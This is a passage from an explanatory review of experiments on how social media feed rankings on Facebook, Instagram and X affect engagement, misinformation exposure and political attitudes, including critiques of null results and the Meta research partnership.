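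The campaign backfired, raising night-time use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during that week, averaged over everyone assigned to it. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in the recommender, rather than to a habit or a new taste. The system used people's reactions to the clips as new evidence of what they liked and adjusted their feeds. After the campaign, their feeds contained a larger share of games and anime, which had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds, and a smaller share of videos about books and cars. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same. If this explanation is right, the system still treated the two groups differently after the bonus ended, because it had already collected different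 evidence about their tastes.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People in the campaign group also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of videos within each category, but a change in the users could produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the clips may have made people more attached to the app. They also expected feeds to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates matched this expectation, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

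A better test would freeze the recommender's model of some users during the campaign, so that any remaining effect on them would have to come from changes in the users themselves. Researchers could then test for a new taste by offering everyone the same unfamiliar videos in random order and comparing what the groups chose. A difference might mean only that some people had discovered a taste they already had. To check for this, researchers could let the comparison group briefly sample the same kind of video beforehand, which should close most of the gap if the taste already existed, but not if it took weeks of exposure to develop.

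## Removing the algorithm: Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let 17 outside academics help design experiments around the US presidential election to test whether ranking changes people's political attitudes. Because clicks and viewing hours can't show such changes, volunteers answered surveys about politics before and after the vote while Meta altered some of their feeds. One experiment replaced the ranking with chronological order, another removed reshared posts, and a third reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics.

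### Chronological feeds

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of volunteers to reverse-chronological feeds and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an announcement from the lead author's university. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

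People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. Some of them went to competitors instead, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). For these people, other companies' recommenders partly replaced Meta's, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of removing ranking altogether.

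The chronological feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, meaning those that had repeatedly posted misinformation. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds because Meta's usual ranking demotes these sources, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains. But uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, so the usual ranking had been promoting it.

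Guess and colleagues had predicted that chronological feeds would reduce polarization and leave people knowing less about the campaign. But the two groups did not differ significantly in issue polarization (disagreement over policies), affective polarization (the gap between a person's feelings toward their own party and toward the other), political knowledge, or voter turnout.

### Reshares and like-minded sources

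Guess also led *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers removed reshared posts from one group's feeds. These people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their attitudes did not detectably change, but they became worse at recognising recent news events. Guess's explanation was that reshares inform people on balance, because more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The loss of knowledge was clear among the participants but less certain once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook users in general.

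The third experiment tested whether echo chambers make people more partisan. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used a Meta model that scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A page's score was the average for its audience. For a random half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted everything from friends, groups and pages on the participant's own side, including non-political posts such as holiday photographs and recipes. The researchers used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

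On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the other group saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from sources in the political middle rather than from opposing sources. People in this group also became more likely to respond to each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to respond to each post from an opposing source.

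The table compares the feeds in all three Facebook experiments:

| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from opposing sources | Untrustworthy content | Uncivil content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | – | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Up by more than two-thirds | Down by almost half |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | Down | Up |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | Down by about a quarter | Down by about a tenth |

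Removing the ranking thus changed the political balance of people's feeds much less than demoting posts from their own side did. In 2020 most posts in a Facebook feed came from accounts the user had chosen, and those accounts tended to share the user's politics, however their posts were ordered. But even the demotion had no measurable effect on the eight attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues had named in advance as their main outcomes, including affective polarization, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims about the election.

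### Reading a null result

Researchers call a result null when their data can't distinguish the effect from zero. The effect may be tiny, or the experiment may be too small to detect it. Readers can tell which from the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. An interval from −0.03 to 0.03 standard deviations would exclude all but very small effects, while one from −0.5 to 0.5 would include substantial effects in either direction.

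In the like-minded experiment, Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight outcomes. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero, and for these they could rule out effects larger than about 0.1. The eighth outcome, how closely people's votes and opinions of the candidates matched their ideology, had an estimate of 0.056, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.111. If that small effect is real, seeing fewer like-minded sources made people slightly more consistent partisans, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts.

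The chronological-feed experiment had about as many Facebook participants and used the same kind of surveys, so it probably had similar precision. Three months of a different feed is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on the average volunteer's attitudes.

Smaller effects could still matter on a platform with 231 million American users. Suppose hostility toward the other party follows a bell curve, and ranking raises everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the ±0.1 bounds. That change would be hard to notice in any one person, but the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.28% to 2.56%, or roughly 650,000 more very hostile people.

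All three experiments also took something away from people who already used Facebook. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language afterwards, but this wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers who ran a later experiment on X similarly suspected, when considering the Meta results, that first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes behaviour.

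The Duolingo comparison shows why removing a feature may not reveal its past effects, but it isn't evidence that Facebook had any. If years of use had fixed people's attitudes, newer users might have responded more when the feed changed. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long ago people had joined. But this was an exploratory check, and even the newest participants had used Facebook before the experiment began. For ethical reasons, the researchers also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

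Effects on society as a whole are even harder to detect by this method. About one American Facebook user in 10,000 took part in each experiment, and everyone else kept the usual ranking. As Milli and colleagues point out, ranking may influence attitudes indirectly by changing what people choose to post. For example, a politician who has learned that angry posts do well on ranked feeds also reaches followers with chronological feeds when she writes them. Both groups read the same posts, so the comparison does not show any effect the posts have on both. The interference that affected Twitter's holdout also occurs here, because friends with ranked feeds pass on posts that the ranking showed them.

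Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and the power stays on. If they raise it at enough substations to cause a blackout, the power goes out everywhere. In both cases, the substations with raised demand look the same as those left alone, and a careless reader would conclude that demand has nothing to do with blackouts. The analogy is a good reason not to infer from a null result among individuals that Facebook is harmless, but it doesn't show that Facebook is harmful. The review cites studies that link the spread of internet access or social media to polarization and hate crime, but those studies can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of everything else that came with that spread.

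### The emergency measures

The experiment also depended on what the "usual ranking" was at the time. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues didn't mention in their article. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

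Using a separate Meta dataset of widely shared links, they found that the proportion of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November 2020, to early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Some of that gap may have come from the emergency changes.

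A rough calculation indicates how much the emergency changes may have widened the gap between the two feeds. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the gap would have been 22%. But the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Adjusting for this makes the ranked figure about 68 and the gap 32%. In both cases, the ordinary ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, though the gap would have been smaller than the published one.

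These figures are approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the ranking changes from that of shifts in the news after the election. They acknowledged that a surge in election misinformation might have enlarged their estimate. The feed also seems to have been changing before election day. A 2024 paper from the Meta project on how posts spread, which Iyer summarizes, found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote, and attributed the drop to content moderation and the emergency measures.

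The criticism's implications for the results on attitudes are less clear. The emergency changes may have calmed the ranked feed, so the experiment could have missed some of the harm that ordinary ranking does. But this could hide a large effect only if people's attitudes responded within weeks to Meta's changes, when they hadn't responded to three months of feeds that were chronological, had no reshares or showed less from like-minded sources. That seems unlikely for effects on individuals, but more plausible if the emergency measures calmed the whole network, because people with chronological feeds would have benefited too.

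The original article had already cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this caveat didn't cover a ranking system that changed during the experiment. *Science*, which had published the article, printed their letter with an editorial about the problem. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both the company and its research partners said it had no control over the paper's conclusions. That defence answers a charge of interference but doesn't settle how the same experiment would have turned out under ordinary conditions.

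*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the project, reports an experiment that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. It found no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had previously seen the most. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in a commentary for UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), that the cut removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. He also notes that the experiment could remove only sources that fact-checkers had caught at least twice, and that the emergency measures had already cleaned up the comparison group's feeds. The result is good evidence that removing those few posts for three months has little effect, but much weaker evidence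 for the broader claim that misinformation has little effect.

### Meta's part in the research

Meta paid for the project and supplied its data. The academics took no money from the company, published their analysis plans before seeing the data, and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and couldn't block publication of the findings.

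Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, spent more than 500 hours observing the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he explained that the academics never had the raw data on individual users, though they could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Meta also refused to let them invent new kinds of feed, which limited the experiments mostly to switching off or turning down things Facebook already did.

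Wagner noticed that Meta's researchers had recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and that they expected these to show the smallest effects. There may have been a practical reason for the order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But as a result, the project's first headlines were mostly about Facebook not changing people's minds. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, encouraged that reading. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), he wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers. Three months of altered feeds in one country can't support a general conclusion about the platforms, and few critics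 claim that social media is the only cause of polarization.

None of this suggests that anyone falsified the results. The likelier risks are that Meta's interests influenced which experiments took place and that outsiders can't fully check the measurements. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, argues that findings are hard to replicate when they rely on a platform's own classifiers. The like-minded experiment, for example, used a Meta classifier to determine which side each participant was on.

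Nobody can now repeat the experiments under the same conditions. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The chronological-feed results for Instagram therefore describe the removal of a much weaker recommender than the one people use today. In April 2025 Meta also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, which ended the system the researchers had used to identify untrustworthy sources.

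## Switching the algorithm on: X in 2023

Everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed before the researchers took it away, so the results couldn't show what happens when someone starts using one. This could be tested on X in 2023, because users could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that switched some people from the chronological feed to the ranked one and others from the ranked feed to the chronological one. The researchers ran it without X's help by paying people to use one of the two settings.

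### Two experiments in one

The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Between July and September 2023, 4,965 of them completed a survey, spent about seven weeks on a feed that the researchers assigned them at random, and completed a second survey.

At the start, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Since the assignment was random, about half of each group had to switch. The researchers compared each group of switchers only with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The result for switching the algorithm on therefore comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed.

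The table shows where each group ended up:

| At the end of the experiment | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
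| Lack a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Fewer people answered the question about Zelensky, Ukraine's president, and just under half of the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican policy issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2). Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any outcome in the table.

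The figure for priorities is an average score, not a count of people who changed sides. Typical scores were zero, a third and two-thirds, so an increase of 4.7 points is equivalent to one person in seven moving up by a third.

On the three political questions, the three groups that had used the ranked feed at some point gave similar answers, and the group that used the chronological feed throughout answered differently. This is the pattern to expect if the ranked feed changes opinions within weeks and removing it doesn't change them back. But the similarity between the three groups could be partly a coincidence, because people who choose a chronological feed differ in other ways from people who keep the default.

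### Opinions and party loyalties

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, to guard against singling out a few questions whose answers shifted by chance. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

One of the researchers, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people use ranked feeds for years. The effect doesn't necessarily keep growing, though. In the table, people who had used the ranked feed all along were hardly more conservative than those who had just switched to it, and were slightly less so on the Trump question.

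Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate should have been near −0.12, well outside that range. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large, so the evidence that the two effects differ is stronger than one result being significant and the other null.

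Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. The estimates were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero, and they were precise, partly because the researchers had asked the same questions before the experiment. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), an announcement from Hodler's university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that party identities may take longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

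The measure also probably left out most independents, who have no party of their own to compare with the other one. It covered 2,278 of the 2,306 Democrats but only 1,059 of the 2,659 Republicans and independents, which is close to the number of Republicans alone. We can therefore learn little from the null result about how independents came to feel about the parties. This matters because Republicans and independents accounted for most of the movement in opinion, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers caution that their sample was too small for reliable comparisons between political groups.

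### How a feed could leave a lasting trace

The proposed explanation for why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects starts with the ranked feed's content. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds, and a language model labelled the posts. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the ranked ones. The share from political activists was higher in the ranked feeds, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The larger increase for conservative posts fits the earlier findings that Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning accounts.

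People then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. Those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative activists more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). The switch did not significantly increase how much they followed news outlets or liberal accounts.

A follow stays in place until the user cancels it, so someone who follows three new activists in July will still see their posts after switching the algorithm off in September. According to Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off had so little effect on opinions because people kept seeing the accounts that had influenced them.

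The extension saved both feeds, whichever one a person was using, so part of this explanation could be checked. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks ended up with more conservative posts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. The share of conservative posts was 9.0 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 60%, and the share of posts from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off made no significant difference to these measures.

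This is the best evidence for the explanation, but the sample is small. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If they resembled the other participants, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed, or about 70 in each group. With so few people, the confidence interval for the 9-point increase runs from 2.6 to 15.5. The increase is also surprisingly large. The share of people following any conservative account rose by less than four points, so even if those extra followers had seen only conservative posts, they would have raised the average by less than four points. People who already followed conservatives may have added more of them, and the volunteers who ran the extension may have been unusual, but the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight.

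Exposure alone also can't explain whom people followed or whose opinions shifted. In the ranked feed, liberal activists' share of posts rose from 12.9% to 16.1% and conservative activists' share rose from 8.4% to 11.0%, but only the conservative activists gained followers. The conservative share of political posts rose much more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), although opinions shifted mainly among the latter.

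Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages. Another study of X suggests why the feed might show Democrats posts that don't persuade them. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the study's researchers found the feed promotes posts that conflict with users' values, especially for left-leaning users. The researchers suspect this happens because people argue with posts they dislike. A Democrat who replies angrily to an activist may get more of that activist's posts without agreeing with them or wanting to follow the account.

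Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but the people whose opinions shifted were still assigned to the ranked feed when they took the final survey. The evidence for persistence comes from long-time users of the ranked feed who switched to the chronological one. The saved chronological feeds show which posts the newly exposed users would have seen if they had switched back, but can't show whether their new opinions would have lasted.

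*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* tests more directly whether followed accounts sustain attitudes. In its experiments, researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Those users felt 23.5% better about the other party than a control group did, and the effect lasted at least six months. This supports the idea that the accounts people follow can sustain an attitude. But Gauthier and colleagues found no change in this attitude when they switched the algorithm on. One possible reason is that participants were paid to unfollow especially partisan accounts, while a ranked feed adds a mixture.

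### Other explanations for the asymmetry

Participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, which makes it harder to explain why the two comparisons gave different results. People who choose a chronological feed may respond more to any change of feed, in which case the accounts they follow need not be the reason. This doesn't undermine either comparison on its own, because people within each group were assigned at random to switch or stay.

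The two groups differed somewhat. Of those who started on the chronological feed, 63% had a college degree, compared with 56% of those who started on the ranked one. The chronological group was also slightly older, more likely to be white, and more likely to use X for serious news. To see whether such differences mattered, the researchers reweighted the participants. If education were the only difference, they would count each graduate in the chronological group as 56 ÷ 63, or about 0.89 of a person, and each non-graduate as 44 ÷ 37, or about 1.19, so that both groups had the same proportion of graduates.

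The results held after reweighting in both directions. The researchers also used people's characteristics to predict their starting feed. The predicted feed did not significantly alter the effects, but the actual one did, so age, education and the other measured characteristics are unlikely explanations. Traits that the survey didn't measure could still play a role. Gauthier and colleagues mention the desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

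A follow-up experiment could remove this uncertainty by moving chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, then returning a random half to the chronological feed. The researchers could also ask some of those returning to unfollow the accounts they had added. If these follows preserve the new opinions, the opinions should fade mainly among those who unfollow the accounts.

Noncompliance is a smaller problem. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension recorded 89% compliance among the people who ran it. The main results are intention-to-treat estimates, so they don't rely on these answers. People who ignored their assignment are unlikely to have created the effect of switching on. They could have hidden part of an effect of switching off, but probably not all of it, because most people complied. The results were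 similar when the researchers estimated the effects for people who complied, and when they kept only those whose compliance the extension had confirmed.

Another 1,078 people took the first survey but not the second, and those who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

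The checks provide less evidence about whether the researchers had planned to look for this difference. Two months before the experiment, Hodler (2023) registered a plan, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, to assign about 3,000 Americans to each feed and compare the groups. Political attitudes were among the main outcomes, with Ukraine as an example, but the public plan didn't mention analysing people separately by their original feed. Widmer told PsyPost that the team hadn't expected such a one-directional result.

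The split makes a large difference. A rough estimate for everyone assigned to the ranked feed, compared with everyone assigned to the chronological one, combines the two results in proportion to the size of each group:

0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The minus sign means that people who left the ranked feed ended up very slightly more conservative than those who stayed. The simple comparison would therefore have shown almost no difference on the combined index.

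There are still good reasons to split the sample by original feed. Assigning people to the ranked feed changes a great deal for those who were using the chronological feed and nothing for those who already had the ranked one. The researchers also asked people which feed they were using before assigning them a new one. But an unexpected pattern in a quarter of the sample needs confirmation from an experiment designed to test it.

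### Facebook and other platforms

The experiment could reconcile the effect on X with the null results from Meta. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on political attitudes on either company's platforms, but switching it on did have an effect on X. Facebook's ranking could likewise have influenced people years before 2020, leaving them with opinions and followed accounts that three months of chronological order didn't undo.

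Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving reduced political polarization in 2018 and reported net votes for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings are consistent with followed accounts having much of the influence, since people who leave the platform no longer see those accounts. But they also lose friends' posts, groups and everything else on Facebook, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the accounts that ranking had led them to follow.

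A simpler explanation is that Facebook's ranking may never have had much effect on these attitudes. In 2020 most of what Facebook users saw came from accounts they had chosen, whereas X's For You feed gave people many more chances to find accounts they didn't follow. Removing Facebook's ranking could produce a null result under either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to switch the ranking on for people who had never used it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, takes the two sets of findings as evidence that persuasion varies by platform, population and time.

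The direction of the effect may also be specific to X. The experiment took place after Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. On this view, the same kind of ranking could push opinion the other way in another country. All four outside experts quoted there praised the study's methods, and their reservations were mostly about how far its results apply elsewhere.

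Nobody appears to have published a replication, and X has since made an exact one harder. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that by early 2025 an algorithm ranked the Following feed too, though it still favoured recent posts. The audit also found that the For You feed showed more posts from the far-right AfD than from any other German party, but it didn't measure anyone's opinions.

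The researchers who ran the X experiment have since registered a trial on Instagram, *Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026). It will include between 1,000 and 5,000 American users aged 18 to 35, half of whom will learn to use the app's own tools for shaping what they see. The researchers will measure political attitudes about six weeks later. The trial may show whether giving people more control over a ranked feed changes their views, but it won't show how the feed affected them when they first joined, because all of the participants already use Instagram.

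## Changing which posts the ranking favours

Experiments that turn a ranking on or off compare only the platform's own feed with a chronological one, but a ranking can promote many things besides engagement. In 2024 three research teams built rankings that promoted other things and tested them on volunteers around the US presidential election. This helps to separate the effect of what a ranking favours from the effect of having one at all. The volunteers read these feeds, whereas the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences was only simulated.

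### Reordering posts in the browser

Two of the teams used a browser extension, which let them change feeds without the platforms' help. When a participant opens a feed, the platform's server sends a batch of ranked posts to the browser. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends the posts' text to the researchers' server. There, a language model or a smaller classifier scores the posts, and a program moves, removes or adds posts according to the scores. The browser then displays the result in the platform's usual design. People in the control group install the same extension, but it leaves their feeds in the original order.

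The detour delays the feed. In one experiment it added about three seconds to the first load, so the researchers imposed the same delay on the control group. Otherwise, people with altered feeds might have used the site less because it was slow.

An extension can rearrange only the posts the platform sends, unless the researchers collect others to add, and it has no effect on phone apps. The platform's recommender also keeps learning from how participants use the altered feed, so it may gradually send them different posts. The measured effect would then include the recommender's adjustments as well as the researchers' change.

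### A week with more or less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile partisan posts on X make people colder toward the other party. *Science* published the final version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. About one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds met this standard.

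The results cover 1,256 people, who used X normally for three days before the researchers changed some of their feeds for a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it took hostile posts that matched a participant's politics from other participants' feeds and added them to that person's feed, which raised exposure by 23%.

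The day after the week ended, participants rated people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility rated them 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Each difference is only narrowly distinguishable from zero. But both experiments would seldom shift ratings in the predicted direction by chance, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

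The two effects were about the same size, even though one change in exposure was four times as large as the other. This may be because the added posts all suited the participant's politics, while the demoted ones came from both sides. The estimates are also imprecise, so the true effects may differ a good deal.

In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people shown more hostile posts reported similar increases. These surveys appeared just after the place where a hostile post was or would have been, so they measured immediate reactions. In the final survey, which asked about the whole week, participants' emotions did not differ significantly from the control groups'. The difference in warmth was still there a day later, but the study ended then, so it can't show how long the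 difference lasted.

Likes and reshares did not change significantly either, but the experiment was too small to show that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing engagement. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and even this doubling could have been due to chance. Later researchers cite *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022), a field experiment that hid toxic posts, as causal evidence that such posts attract engagement, which a platform could lose by demoting them.

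### Five rankings on three platforms

Beknazar-Yuzbashev also helped run a much larger test of alternative rankings, which measured mental well-being as well as polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five rankings that each worked across Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition among researchers. The team chose the other two, which used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded them. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

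The table gives each ranking's effect in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistically significant effects. "Bridging" is the researchers' word for content that appeals to people on both sides of a divide or helps them understand each other.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with reasoning, compassion, personal stories and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
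| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats, moral outrage and the like | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
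| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five pooled | – | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The two Jigsaw rankings differ only in their formulas. Uprank Bridging orders posts by B, the average of six scores for bridging qualities. The other ranking subtracts two penalties:

score = B − ½D − ½T

D is an average score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is an average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a well-argued but furious post has B = 0.6, D = 0.5 and T = 0.3, while a polite question has B = 0.4, with D and T both at 0.1. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first. With the penalties, the furious post scores 0.20 and the question scores 0.30, so the question ranks first.

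The last row of the table combines everyone with any of the new rankings into one group. Stray and colleagues registered this comparison in advance. The pooled estimate is more precise because the combined group has about 7,000 people, while each ranking alone has about 1,400.

Pooling the results can show that rankings of this general kind reduce polarization on average, but not which ones do. Only two of the five had a significant effect by themselves, but the differences between the five are small enough to be due to chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, describes as encouraging the fact that all five estimates are in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five rankings were compared with the same control group. If that group had happened to become unusually polarized,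 every ranking would appear to have helped.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the pooled effect on polarization, but a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005. The decline in users' experience would pass that test. The researchers measured it by asking whether people had recently made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The evidence that the new rankings made social media slightly less pleasant is therefore statistically stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

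The paper's abstract also reports that the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. This result is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the change, about −3.0 to 0.1 degrees, includes zero. Stray and colleagues compare it with the roughly two degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier study's figure is for warmth toward the other party alone.

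Most other outcomes did not detectably change, including empathy toward the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news, which Add News was meant to improve. The effect on mental well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.03, so any average benefit or harm was probably very small. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

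### Time, dropouts and phones

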